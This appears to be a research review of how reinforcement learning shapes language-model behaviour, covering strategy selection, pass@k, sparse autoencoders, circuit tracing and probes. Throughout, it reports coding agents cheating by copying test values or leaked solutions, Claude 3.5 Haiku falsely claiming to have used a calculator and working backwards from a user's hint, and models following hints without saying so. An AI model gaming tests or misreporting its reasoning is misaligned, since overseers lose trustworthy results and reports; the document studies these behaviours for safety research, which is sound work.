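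Some evidence comes from models without planted strategies. The coding agents in *Shortcutting the Fix* mostly stopped exploiting leaked solutions when told to work independently, so one set of weights could produce both behaviours. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained Qwen3.5-2B 60 times from the same starting point, on the same prompts in the same order, and let the model choose its own rewards. The runs produced noticeably different personas. Some claimed human-like feelings, one took on the identity of a Party loyalist, and another praised its own answer as "a full Band 10/10".

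Before training, the model always identified itself as Qwen and always denied having feelings. The 60 results may be draws from personas that the model already had but that were too rare to show up, or training may have assembled the personas from smaller habits. The final behaviour alone can't show which explanation is right, and Zhong calls the work a toy project.

### Predicting traits without identifying strategies

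We can also ask which properties of outputs become more common, without first dividing the model into strategies. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research and collaborators, 2026) introduces *Trait Selection Decomposition*, a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. The researchers verified it empirically across training pipelines and models. Most arguments about why traits spread are qualitative, and the researchers want measurements that can be used to compare and test them. Knowing which pressures make misaligned traits more common would also help developers address the root cause.

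The replicator equation gives a simple example of a calculation at the level of traits. Treat every possible output to one prompt as its own strategy. If a fraction p of the outputs have some trait, and those outputs earn m on average, then p changes at the rate

p(m − R̄)

If 10% of outputs have the trait and receive a reward of 0.7, while the rest receive 0.5, then the mean reward R̄ is 0.52 and the trait grows at a rate of 0.018.

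A trait can become more common in this way without causing any reward. In the main experiment, the reward didn't depend on names, but "I am Alice" still went from half of the outputs to nearly all of them because it accompanied correct answers on A. So if outputs mention the test file more often as training proceeds, we can't conclude that reading the test file earned the reward.

With many prompts, the baseline matters too. Suppose code comments appear in 80% of outputs on an easy task that the model always solves, and in 20% of outputs on a hard task that it never solves. If the tasks are equally common, commented outputs have an average reward of 0.8 and uncommented ones 0.2, even though comments make no difference on either task. *Bottom-up Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a common training method that compares each output's reward only with those of other outputs for the same question,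 so this method would not favour comments here.

The formula treats outputs as separate, but an update to a neural network usually changes the probability of many outputs at once. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), which studies strategy selection in reasoning training, accounts for this with a coefficient K_ij that links the change in output i to the reward of output j.

The expression p(m − R̄) does not describe what happens inside the network. The trait could be a separate strategy, a side effect of one, or just a word. So even a perfect forecast of how often the trait appears would not show that the model chooses among separate strategies.

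### Problems with treating a model as a mixture

In the mixture equation, a model picks one strategy and uses it for the whole output, but a real language model can switch strategies at any token. A coding agent might work honestly for an hour, fail the tests, and then write the tests' expected values into its program. If an agent starts every run honestly but has a 5% chance of turning to a shortcut at each of ten steps, about 40% of its runs will contain a shortcut.

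We can keep the equation by adding "try honestly, then cheat" as another strategy, but two options at each of ten steps give 1,024 possible sequences, and a mixture with a component for each explains very little. A more natural description is that the weights change during the run. The original equation may still be adequate for short answers, or for runs in which the model commits to one strategy early, as it does once it has written "I am Alice".

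Shared circuitry is a more serious problem for the view that the strategies are separate mechanisms. Alice and Bob both have to read the question and work out the answer, probably using the ability Gemma had from the start. They could differ only in a small gate that compares the name with the label and then either lets the answer through or produces a refusal. The mixture equation would then describe the outputs well, even though the network contained a single question-answering mechanism and a gate.

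Shared circuits also undermine the assumption that training leaves the strategies fixed. If Alice and Bob use the same circuits, practice as Alice could make Bob more accurate even as Bob becomes rarer. *Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026) describes selection and improvement as happening together, with highly rewarded behaviours becoming more skilful while their underlying motivations displace others. A rise in reward could come from either process. In the main experiment, accuracy returned to roughly Gemma's original level, which suggests that selection caused most of the rise, but ordinary training has no such baseline for comparison.

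Many different mixtures produce the same outputs, and this is the hardest problem to get around. We could replace Alice and Bob with "Always", which answers on both labels, and "Never", which refuses on both. If the model uses each half the time, it answers half of the A prompts and half of the B prompts, as before. The names don't distinguish the two pairs either, because "Always" could use the name Alice on A and Bob on B, and "Never" could do the opposite. So we can't tell which pair is the right description by sampling from the starting model, however many samples we take.

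The two descriptions lead to opposite predictions about training. If reward on A selects Alice, accuracy on B should fall to zero, but if it selects "Always", accuracy on B should rise. Accuracy fell, so the Alice and Bob description was the useful one. The experiment showed that this network tied behaviours together by name.

In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) starts from the idea that circuits are units that training selects, but finds that the predictions depend heavily on what exactly counts as a circuit. The essay instead proposes looking for things that training selects together and defining circuits from those. This avoids assuming the boundaries in advance, but the proposal is still incomplete.

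### What would an internal choice look like?

Given the prompt and the words "I am", the network in the Alice and Bob model computes roughly equal probabilities for the two names, and the random sampler picks one. Until then, the activations are the same in runs that become Alice and runs that become Bob, so no feature in them can show which name will be picked, although one might set the odds. After sampling, the written name records the choice, and later computation depends on it.

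The activations of a model without planted names could contain a similar record. A plausible place to look is in what *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* calls "motivations", high-level features that sit between the model's inputs and the lower-level features that select tokens. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, adopts a definition that suggests how to test them. A cognitive pattern is a computation that influences the model's actions, and its influence is how much the actions would have differed without it.

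Several results together would make a good case for an internal choice in, say, a coding agent that sometimes copies expected values from the tests:

- Some feature separates future honest runs from future cheating runs on the same prompt, after their texts have diverged but before either has done anything that reveals its strategy. A probe could find this, though the feature might only reflect a harmless difference in wording.
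- Changing that feature midway through a run changes the strategy and leaves the skill intact. Pushing an honest run towards cheating should produce a working exploit, and pushing a cheating run the other way should produce a competent attempt at a fix. If steering only makes the code worse, the researchers have damaged the model without finding a switch.
- At intermediate strengths, most runs follow one strategy or the other, and the strength changes how many follow each. If the outputs instead blend smoothly from honest to dishonest, separate strategies are a poor description.
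- Continuations drawn from the same midpoint mostly use the same strategy. If half of them cheat and half don't, the run had not yet committed at that point.

If reward training has made a model cheat almost every time, researchers could run a further test by restoring only the candidate feature to the values it had before that training. If honest solutions return at about their old frequency and quality, training mainly changed which strategy the model chooses. If they return but are much better or worse than before, training also changed the mechanism that produces them. If they don't return, the result is harder to interpret, because the honest strategy might be gone or the researchers might have restored the wrong feature.

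## Does training for reward build new computation or strengthen what exists?

In the Alice and Bob experiment, Barzdukas and colleagues knew which strategies the model had before reward training because they had planted them. Nobody has a complete list of the strategies in an ordinary model. When RLVR makes such a model better at mathematics, it may have made existing abilities more reliable or built a new computation. There is evidence for both, and part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. Most of this evidence concerns honest success, where the model earns its reward with a correct answer.

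### Measuring ability with pass@k

Researchers usually approach the question with *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a single attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the expected pass@k on that problem is

1 − (1 − p)^k

and a benchmark score averages this over all problems. A problem that the model solves 1% of the time has a pass@1 of 1% but a pass@256 of about 92%.

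If the base model (the model before reward training) can solve a problem at least once in 256 attempts, and the trained model solves it on the first attempt, training seems only to have made an existing solution more likely. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) describes a debate based on such comparisons. Yue and colleagues (2025) argued that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) often improves a model's success within a few attempts without adding to the problems it can solve in many attempts. The ProRL project (2025) argued that longer training lets a model solve some problems that the base model failed to solve even with extensive sampling.

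Pass@k can fall at large k while pass@1 rises. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, explain this as polarisation, in which training pushes some problems towards certain success and others towards certain failure. For example, if the success rate rises from 30% to 90% on one problem and falls from 5% to 0% on another, average pass@1 rises from 17.5% to 45%, but average pass@64 falls from 98% to 50%.

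A rare success in the base model doesn't show that the trained model uses the same circuit, because pass@k counts correct final answers however the model reached them. A base model might guess the answer to a geometry problem once in 100 attempts, and the trained model might work it out every time. Both would count as solving it under pass@256. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a model that earned the reward on a hard geometry problem by writing only the answer, 40. When the researchers trained the model on that problem alone, its average response shrank from 511 tokens to 46, and its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark fell from 65.0% to 48.4%. The rewarded output came from a different strategy than the model's usual step-by-step working, and training spread that strategy to other problems.

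To establish that training strengthened computation the base model already had, researchers would have to find the components that cause the base model's rare successes and show that the trained model depends on the same ones. Even a match between the two models' written steps wouldn't be enough evidence.

Zero successes are also weak evidence that an ability is absent. If a model fails all n attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, or 0.3% for 1,024 attempts. Reward training may draw many more samples than that, and it can reinforce a success that never appeared in the evaluation.

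### Gains from existing abilities

Some of the measured gain from RLVR has little to do with reasoning. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, rewarded a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, only if it gave the correct number inside an answer tag or box. On one problem, the base model reached the correct answer, 7, but left out the tag. The trained model wrote essentially the same arithmetic and added the tag.

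To see what had changed inside, they trained one sparse autoencoder on activations pooled from the base model and the checkpoints saved during training. Each feature therefore had the same direction throughout. Only about ten of the 12,288 features changed substantially, and the changes were largest near the output. The strengthened features responded to arithmetic operators, mathematical formatting and breaks between steps. The researchers then added the directions of these features to the base model's activations:

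| Model | Correct and tagged | Correct in any format | Tagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Base model with added features | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| Model after training | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

Du and colleagues say that steering recovers around 80% of the gain from training. They don't show the calculation, and the figures in the table imply slightly more than 100%. Either way, most of the recovered gain is in tagging answers correctly. When answers in any format are counted, accuracy barely differs between the base and trained models. This is good evidence that a short training run taught the model to present its answers properly, but it is little evidence of how training improves reasoning.

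Their other experiments address that question more directly. When they continued training for 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate, accuracy counting correct answers in any format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. Removing a set of features they identified as involved in arithmetic cut the trained model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing formatting features had almost no effect. But activating the arithmetic features in the base model recovered only 6 percentage points of a gain of about 34.

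The arithmetic features stay active while the trained model writes its answer, but fade in the base model. This result doesn't fit either side of the debate neatly, because the features exist before training, yet the trained model sustains them in some way that a constant push doesn't reproduce.

Prompting changes no weights, so any gain it produces was available without training. Showing the base model a few worked examples raised its GSM8K accuracy from 39.6% to 74.8%, which is nearly all of the gain from training, which reached 76.0%. On the harder MATH-500, examples raised accuracy from 36.0% to 45.2%, only about a third of the gain from training, which reached 61.4%.

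The pooled autoencoder could have missed a new mechanism, although it was more likely to detect one than an autoencoder trained only on the base model, which would have no feature for a direction that appeared later. Du and colleagues collected its training activations at the last token of each prompt, before the model had written anything, so it might have no feature for a computation that starts halfway through a solution. The autoencoder also left just over half of the variation in activations unexplained, and ranking features by their average change would hide one that matters on only a few problems.

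### Choosing and improving known strategies

In a more controlled experiment, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026, *Select and Improve*) looked for new strategies in the model's written output. They gave Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct arithmetic problems modulo 11, with the numbers replaced by arbitrary symbols. In evaluation problems, the model applied a list of operations to a known starting number. In inversion problems, it was given the result and had to find the starting number. They taught some copies of the model to reason forwards from the start, some backwards from the result, and some to use either strategy at random. They taught these strategies on problems of two to five steps, then applied reinforcement learning on problems of six to nine.

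| Strategies taught | Problem type | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | Evaluation | 97.1% | 99.3% |
| Forward only | Inversion | 10.7% | 11.0% |
| Backward only | Evaluation | 11.9% | 11.6% |
| Backward only | Inversion | 38.9% | 96.0% |
| Both | Evaluation | 64.3% | 97.1% |
| Both | Inversion | 27.1% | 94.1% |

Within about 40 training steps, the model with both strategies learned to reason forwards on evaluation problems and backwards on inversion problems. Its mixture weights, w_i(x), therefore depend on the prompt, as the Alice and Bob results had suggested. Accuracy kept rising after the model had settled on the right strategy for each problem, so the strategies were also improving. A model taught only one strategy never discovered the other.

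The models had little chance to discover it, though. With 11 possible answers, random guessing succeeds 9% of the time, and the forward-only model started at 10.7% on long inversion problems. Most of its rewarded answers were probably lucky guesses, so training had hardly any sound reasoning to reinforce.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues classified strategies by applying simple rules to the written output, so they could recognise a new strategy only if it changed the text. Backward reasoning on inversion problems rose from 38.9% to 96.0%, but a reorganised circuit could by then have been producing the same written steps. The finding of "no novel patterns" therefore applies to strategies and does not establish whether the mechanism changed.

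### Little change in error detection or stored weights

Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, examined 13 training checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, an open model, on GSM8K. Pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. Pass@256, which they measured on 128 problems at five of the checkpoints, rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, a difference of about three problems. The range of problems the model could solve didn't shrink, but there is only slight evidence that it grew.

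They also took problems that the model had solved correctly and planted a mistake in an early step, for instance by adding 3 to a number. They trained probes to detect these mistakes from the activations and scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a random example with a mistake above a random one without, so guessing scores 0.5. For the added 3, the probes scored between 0.798 and 0.840 at all 13 checkpoints, a spread smaller than the statistical uncertainty. Results for two other kinds of mistake were similarly flat. Another probe, trained to tell early checkpoints from late ones, scored 0.93 at the final answer token and close to 0.5 during the reasoning. The method could therefore detect change, and it found that change at the output, as in the work by Du and colleagues.

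The main weakness is that the first checkpoint comes after 200 steps of RLVR, so the study has no measurement from before training. In the run that Du and colleagues examined, about 86% of the feature strengthening happened in the first 50 steps. If OLMo-2-1B changed as quickly, Bangera and Gupta began measuring after most of the change had happened. Their probes also looked only for planted mistakes, and a model could learn a new way of solving problems without making those mistakes easier or harder to detect.

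The weights also seem to change only modestly. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after training. RLVR left 36% to 92% of the stored weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, left 0.6% to 18.8%. Part of the difference comes from rounding, because the usual number format discards very small updates. With a higher learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity of the changes disappeared.

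Five RLVR runs that started from the same model, but used different data and algorithms, changed sets of weights that overlapped more than chance would predict. This suggests that the existing network strongly influences which weights training changes. It doesn't show whether those changes create a new circuit, because a small gate like the one that could separate Alice from Bob might need very few weights.

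### Shortcuts that the base model hardly ever wrote

The best evidence for new computation comes from tasks in which the base model's usual method is too long. Abdulsalam and colleagues trained a small network from scratch on a system of rules for rewriting strings of letters. One rule might turn "ae" into "c", and another "bc" into "a". The network then had to reduce a long string to a given letter within 256 tokens. The reward depended only on the format and the final letter, so a solution with an invalid step could still earn it. On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time took more tokens than the limit allowed.

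The base network had 1,024 attempts at each of 80 test problems. It solved 17.5% of them and none of the 32 at the two hardest levels. After reinforcement learning, the network could solve problems at those levels within 16 attempts.

It did so by writing compressed steps, which the researchers call *macros*. With the two rules above, "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a", but the trained network learned to go straight from "bae" to "a". Macros became common only after about 5,000 training iterations and overtook single-rule steps at around 12,500.

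The training method affected which shortcuts survived. Fine-tuning the network on its own successful answers also produced macros, but it produced many more invalid shortcuts, because imitation copies every step of a successful answer, including the bad ones. The reinforcement learning method, *GRPO*, compares answers to the same prompt. Whether a type of step becomes more common depends on the sign of

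k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)

where G is the number of sampled answers, n is the number that succeed, and k⁺ and k⁻ are the numbers of successful and failed answers that contain the step. A step in half of the successes and 80% of the failures therefore becomes less common.

In the letter system, each macro is a fixed string, so the network might have just memorised useful pairs such as "bae" and "a". Abdulsalam and colleagues addressed this by training a larger pretrained model, Qwen3-4B, to simplify logic circuits. The variable names changed from problem to problem, so memorised strings would not help. They replaced the gate names with unfamiliar tokens, taught the model to remove one gate at a time, and then trained it by reinforcement learning with a limit of 128 tokens.

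Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 39 of 40 circuits whose one-gate-at-a-time solutions fitted within the limit, but it rarely solved longer ones, even with 1,024 attempts. Afterwards, with 16 attempts, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits at four increasing levels of difficulty. Every success on those longer circuits contained at least one valid macro. So on this task, the rewarded outputs on hard problems used a different strategy from the one-gate-at-a-time solutions the model learned first.

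The table below shows how far the macros generalised. The symbol ⊕ means "exactly one of the two is true", so Y ⊕ Y is always false and Y ⊕ ¬Y is always true.

| Simplification | Required during reinforcement learning? | Correct uses |
|---|---|---|
| X ⊕ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X ∧ (Y ⊕ ¬Y) → X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X ∨ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X ∧ Y) ∨ X → X | No | 0 of 11 |

The first three remove a part of the circuit whose value never changes. The model learned that operation well enough to use it in a form that training never required. The fourth is a standard law of logic with a different structure, and the model never applied it.

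These results are more informative about internal computation than most behavioural evidence. When the model writes a macro, it no longer writes the intermediate result, so its activations must connect the start of the step to its end. Still, the researchers checked only the written steps and did not look inside the network. Qwen3-4B had presumably seen a lot of Boolean algebra in pretraining, and reinforcement learning may have connected the unfamiliar gate tokens to that knowledge. Its failure on the fourth simplification is some evidence against this, since general knowledge of Boolean algebra would probably include that simplification.

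Macros also depended on what the network had learned in pretraining. In the letter system, they developed reliably only if pretraining had included runs of consecutive simplifications. A control network that saw about as many simplifications, but fewer in a row, did much worse. During reinforcement learning, the network could choose only among its five most probable tokens at each position, so every macro it discovered was made of tokens to which it already assigned a fairly high probability.

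### New abilities from better steps

Wang and colleagues argue that a model can gain a new ability even if training only strengthens old skills. The arithmetic is the same as in the ten-step bug fix, but applied to training instead of sampling. If a problem needs five independent steps and the model gets each right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵). If training raises each step to 70%, the model solves the problem about 17% of the time (0.7⁵).

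In one study, researchers trained models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on single operations in four artificial algebraic systems, one of them based on a Rubik's cube. The test problems combined two to five operations, which the training never did. Of the problems that the base models had failed in all 128 attempts, the trained models solved 22.6% at least one time in eight, with an average success rate of around 60%. The success rate on whole problems correlated with the product of the success rates on the separate steps, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96.

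Wang and colleagues call this a new capability because they define capability by what a model can solve in practice. That definition is reasonable for someone deciding how to use a model. But the mechanism they propose is the same computation working better, so their result supports the view that training strengthens existing circuits rather than building new ones.

Failing all 128 attempts is also weak evidence that a base model lacked an ability. A model with a 0.24% success rate per attempt has about a 73% chance of failing all 128, but about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024 attempts. The base models could probably already solve some of the problems counted as newly solvable.

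### Features that seem to appear during training

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* makes the most direct claim that training creates new internal features. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on competition mathematics and followed 24,576 features through 29 checkpoints. They scored each feature by how selectively it responded to words associated with reasoning. Thirteen features scored near zero at first and clearly above zero by the end. One responded to the phrase "The final answer is", another to "we can write", and another to headings that break a problem into parts. The researchers conclude that RLVR built these features from scratch.

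The evidence doesn't establish whether training built new features or strengthened existing ones. The score compares a feature's activity on reasoning words with its activity on other text, so an active feature can score near zero if it is equally active on both. If each checkpoint was measured on its own answers, the score of a feature for "The final answer is" could also rise because the model began to write that phrase more often. Giving the base and trained models the same text would distinguish this from a change in the feature itself. The earliest checkpoint came after two training steps, so the comparison doesn't include the base model. No experiment removed the features to test whether the model needed them.

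The choice of dictionary also matters. The researchers trained theirs on the final model, so it describes that model well. An old feature that training had only rotated could therefore respond weakly at first and look new. Du and colleagues trained their autoencoder on all checkpoints together, which gives it different limitations. In their results, the features for formatting and breaks between steps appeared as existing features that became stronger. "The final answer is" is a similar kind of formatting, so the two studies may describe much the same change, one as creation and the other as amplification.

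New features aren't necessarily useful. Training only on hard problems produced 35 features that did not emerge in the same way at the other difficulty levels, compared with five for easy problems and four for medium ones. But training on hard problems also gave the lowest average accuracy of the three, and the researchers think the features without a clear meaning are probably statistical artefacts.

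### How far the findings agree

Much of the conflict disappears once "new" is defined. If it means solving problems the base model practically never solved, reinforcement learning can produce new abilities, as the circuit and algebra experiments show. If it means writing a kind of step the base model rarely or never wrote, the macros count as new, but the results of *Select and Improve* do not. If it means a circuit that did not exist before, none of these experiments makes the causal comparison needed to tell whether training created one.

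The tasks differed in what the networks could learn through training. Abdulsalam and colleagues included many problems that the network could already solve, so macros could appear in successful answers before the network needed them for harder problems. The length limit then favoured those macros. The one-strategy models of Krishnamurthy and colleagues had no similar way to get from guessing to the missing strategy.

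Prior skills probably also explain a second disagreement. Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that a model learned to solve chains of three to five problems only if it had already been trained on chains of two, but the models of Wang and colleagues improved on combined operations after training only on single ones. These were general-purpose models that may already have been able to work through a long expression, in which case they only needed to get better at the single steps.

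Most of the evidence for strengthening comes from small models and short runs. The run with the 13 emerging features lasted 58 steps, and the runs in *Select and Improve* lasted 500 to 1,000. In the letter system, macros took thousands of iterations to become common, and Du and colleagues saw reasoning improve later than formatting. Steps in different set-ups aren't directly comparable, but a short experiment could easily end before a slower process had much effect. So these results are a poor guide to commercial training on the scale of Reflection's 100 million attempts.

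The circuit-simplifying model would be a good place to look for a new mechanism, because researchers know which outputs contain macros and can check every step. They could identify the components that the trained model needs for macros but not for removing one gate at a time, then restore those components' weights from before reward training. If the model stopped producing macros but could still remove single gates, training must have changed something specific to macros. Researchers would then need to start a macro for the earlier model and see whether it could finish it correctly. If it could, the computation probably existed before reward training, which mainly made the model use it.

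## Can two equally rewarded answers come from different circuits?

A grader that checks only the final answer gives the same reward whether a model worked the answer out or took it from a hint. Researchers have traced both kinds of computation inside a commercial language model, and others have partly located the layers that recall leaked answers.

A model's written reasoning doesn't reliably show which computation produced its answer. *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, a July 2026 essay in Quanta Magazine, describes an experiment in which a model did just as well on a formal reasoning task after researchers replaced its correct reasoning steps with incorrect or irrelevant ones.

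### How to trace a computation

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe a way to draw the steps that led a model to one particular token. The drawing is called an *attribution graph*. Language models alternate between attention layers, which move information from one token to another, and MLP layers, which process the information at each token. The method works mainly on the MLP layers:

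1. The researchers train a *transcoder*, a second network that imitates the MLP layers using features, only a few of which are active at a time. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, it reproduces what an MLP layer does to its input.
2. They run the original model on one prompt and record where its attention layers moved information. They then hold those attention patterns fixed. Wherever the transcoder's output differs from the original, they add an "error node" that makes up the difference.
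3. They calculate how much each active feature s contributes to each later feature t. The contribution is a_s × w_st, where a_s is the activation of s and w_st is the strength of the connection on this prompt. With attention fixed, the contributions add up exactly to the input of t.
4. They delete the weak nodes and connections. This usually removes about nine in ten nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour.

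A graph built with a transcoder is a hypothesis about how the original model works, because the transcoder might reproduce the outputs of the MLP layers by different means. To test it, researchers change the features in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the paper's attribution graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which helped produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

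### Computed, guessed and worked backwards

The same study traced three pieces of mathematics written by Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the first, the model needed the square root of 0.64. The graph showed it computing the square root of 64, and the model wrote the correct value, 0.8.

In the second, the model needed cos(23423), which it couldn't work out directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none. The graph contained no sign of a real calculation, and Lindsey and colleagues concluded that the model was probably guessing. They couldn't rule out a calculation that the graph didn't capture.

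The third prompt asked for the same cosine, but the user also said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model would next multiply the cosine by 5. In the graph, features for the user's 4 and for the coming multiplication by 5 combined to produce 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. The model then wrote 0.8 as if it were the cosine.

The model wrote 0.8 in two of the three cases, once by taking a square root and once by dividing the user's answer by 5. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 made the model less likely to write 0.8 for the cosine. When the researchers varied the user's suggested answer, the model's reasoning on the cosine problem consistently ended at whatever the user had suggested. On the square root problem, it always reached the correct answer, though it sometimes second-guessed itself.

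Varying the hint gives particularly good evidence because it doesn't depend on the transcoder or on anyone's labels for the features. But the prompts were different and no grader scored the answers, so this isn't quite a comparison of equally rewarded outputs. A correct hint from the user would have provided that comparison, since working backwards from it gives a correct answer.

Each case had only one main example. Lindsey and colleagues call their examples existence proofs, and say the method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try. They also chose these prompts with a good idea of what they would find, which is easier than searching an ordinary output for an unknown cause.

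The graphs also omit much of the computation. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a reconstruction error of about 22%. Ameisen and colleagues ran more tests on a smaller, 18-layer model. When they replaced its MLP layers with a transcoder and left out the error nodes, the most likely next token stayed the same in only half of the test cases. In the graphs for that model, about 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt, and the rest came from error nodes, which nobody can interpret.

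The graphs also hold attention patterns fixed, so the graph for the hint shows what the model did with the user's 4, but not why its attention layers picked up the 4. This selection might be the most important difference between honest work and working backwards. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later extended the graphs to explain attention patterns in terms of features.

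### Several circuits behind one answer

Even a single answer often comes from more than one pathway. In the Dallas example, the graph also linked Dallas to Austin without going through Texas. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the sum as near 92, another computed its last digit as 5, and together they produced 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the 1. Lindsey and colleagues found parallel pathways on almost every prompt they studied.

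*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) reports a similar result for simple facts. A model can complete "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with "German" using either of two different minimal paths through its layers. The researchers also found backup paths.

Redundant pathways make it harder to test whether two answers have different causes. Suppose a model has memorised the answer to a problem and can also solve it. If either pathway is enough by itself, removing just one won't change the answer, so a researcher who removed them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Two rewarded answers might also use both pathways in different proportions, in which case neither answer can be cleanly attributed to one circuit.

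### Detecting that a hint changed the answer

Tracing circuits by hand is slow, so Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) used probes to study hints on a much larger scale in *Catching rationalization in the act*. They tested Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B on multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks. Each model answered every question without a hint, then again with a hint towards each choice in turn. The hint was an expert's opinion, an answer the model had supposedly already given, or a tag in the prompt marking that choice as correct.

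The researchers called an answer *motivated* if the model switched to the hinted choice, *aligned* if it would have picked that choice anyway, and *resistant* if it kept its original answer despite the hint. Motivated and aligned answers to the same hinted prompt are identical, so a grader would reward them equally. The researchers then removed responses whose reasoning contained words such as "hint" or "expert", except when the hint took the form of an earlier answer. As a result, most of the remaining reasoning contained no sign that the hint had played any part.

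Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes separated motivated answers from all others with an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.82. At separating motivated answers from aligned ones only, these early probes did about as well as GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model that read the complete reasoning. Probes applied after the reasoning did better than GPT-5-nano, by a wide margin for Qwen and Gemma and a smaller one for Llama. A stronger model might have done better from the text, so the comparison doesn't establish that the text lacked the information needed to separate the answers.

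The researchers also trained probes to identify which choice the hint had favoured. At the end of the reasoning, the probes were over 86% accurate for Qwen and Gemma in every setting. In one test with Qwen, accuracy at layer 20 was 99% at the start of the reasoning, fell in the middle to near the 25% expected from guessing, and returned to 95% near the end. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest the model returns to the hint as it prepares to answer. *Detecting Motivated Reasoning in the Internal Representations of Language Models* describes the same signal at the end of the reasoning in another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

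Information about the hint was easy to recover even when the model hadn't followed it, so finding that information is not evidence that the hint caused the answer. The probe for motivated answers is more relevant, but it may detect something simpler than a separate circuit. A model is more likely to switch to the hinted choice when it is unsure, and a probe could score well by detecting low confidence in that choice. Mirtaheri and Belkin didn't alter the activations to see whether the answers changed, and they list this as future work. The hint did make a difference to the answers they labelled as motivated, because the model answered differently without it.

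### A circuit for recalling leaked answers

Earlier researchers had found that Qwen2.5-Math models improved on standard benchmarks even when reinforcement learning rewarded random or incorrect answers. One explanation was that the models had seen the test problems in pretraining, and that almost any reward training made them better at recalling the answers. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the circuit responsible.

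They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B before and after such training. The score that matters here is whether the benchmark accepts the answer, since the training reward had little to do with correctness. They assumed that problems the model got wrong before training and right afterwards were leaked, and compared these "newly solved" problems with ones it had solved both times. They used LiveMathBench, which they considered free of leaks, as a control.

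The first evidence was behavioural. After training, the model was better at completing a newly solved MATH-500 problem from only part of its text and giving the answer, but it showed no visible improvement on LiveMathBench. The researchers also measured *perplexity*, which is lower the better a model predicts a text. As training went on, perplexity fell for the answers to MATH-500 problems but rose for the full text of problem and answer, which means the model was getting worse at predicting the problems. Llama and OLMo models given the same training got worse at predicting both the answers and the problems.

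To find the layers involved, Yan and colleagues copied activations from the trained model into the original one, a layer at a time, and measured how much of the accuracy improvement each copy recovered. Copying MLP outputs recovered more than copying attention. Recovery was high up to layer 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21. They concluded that layers 18 to 20 (the "anchor") trigger recall, and that later layers (the "adapters") have adapted to pass the recalled answer on. But recovery was also high in much earlier layers, so this test doesn't single out layers 18 to 20 on its own.

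A probe best separated newly solved problems from always-solved ones at layer 20. This is consistent with recall starting just before that layer, but the newly solved problems were also harder for the original model, so the probe might partly detect difficulty.

The most informative experiment mixed the weights of the two models. The table gives accuracy on newly solved problems from MinervaMath, another benchmark that the researchers believed had leaked:

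| Where the trained weights were used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everywhere (the trained model) | 88% |
| Everywhere except MLP layers 18–20 | 72% |
| Everywhere except MLP layers 21–22 | 78% |
| Only layers 18–22 | 46% |
| Only layers 18–20 | 42% |
| Only layers 21–22 | 32% |
| Nowhere (the original model) | 50% |

Restoring the original weights in layers 18 to 20 removed 16 of the 38 percentage points gained in training. On MATH-500, it reduced accuracy from 98% to 86%, compared with 78% for the original model. Results on always-solved problems hardly changed. These layers therefore contribute to the gain, but they are not enough to produce it, because a model with trained weights only in layers 18 to 22 did slightly worse than the original. Yan and colleagues accept that recall is partly distributed across the network.

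The 78% is odd because the newly solved problems were supposed to be ones the original model got wrong. Many of its failures may have been unlucky samples or badly formatted answers. If so, the model could already solve some of the "leaked" problems some of the time. The figure also suggests that training mostly made existing successes more reliable, whether they came from recall or reasoning.

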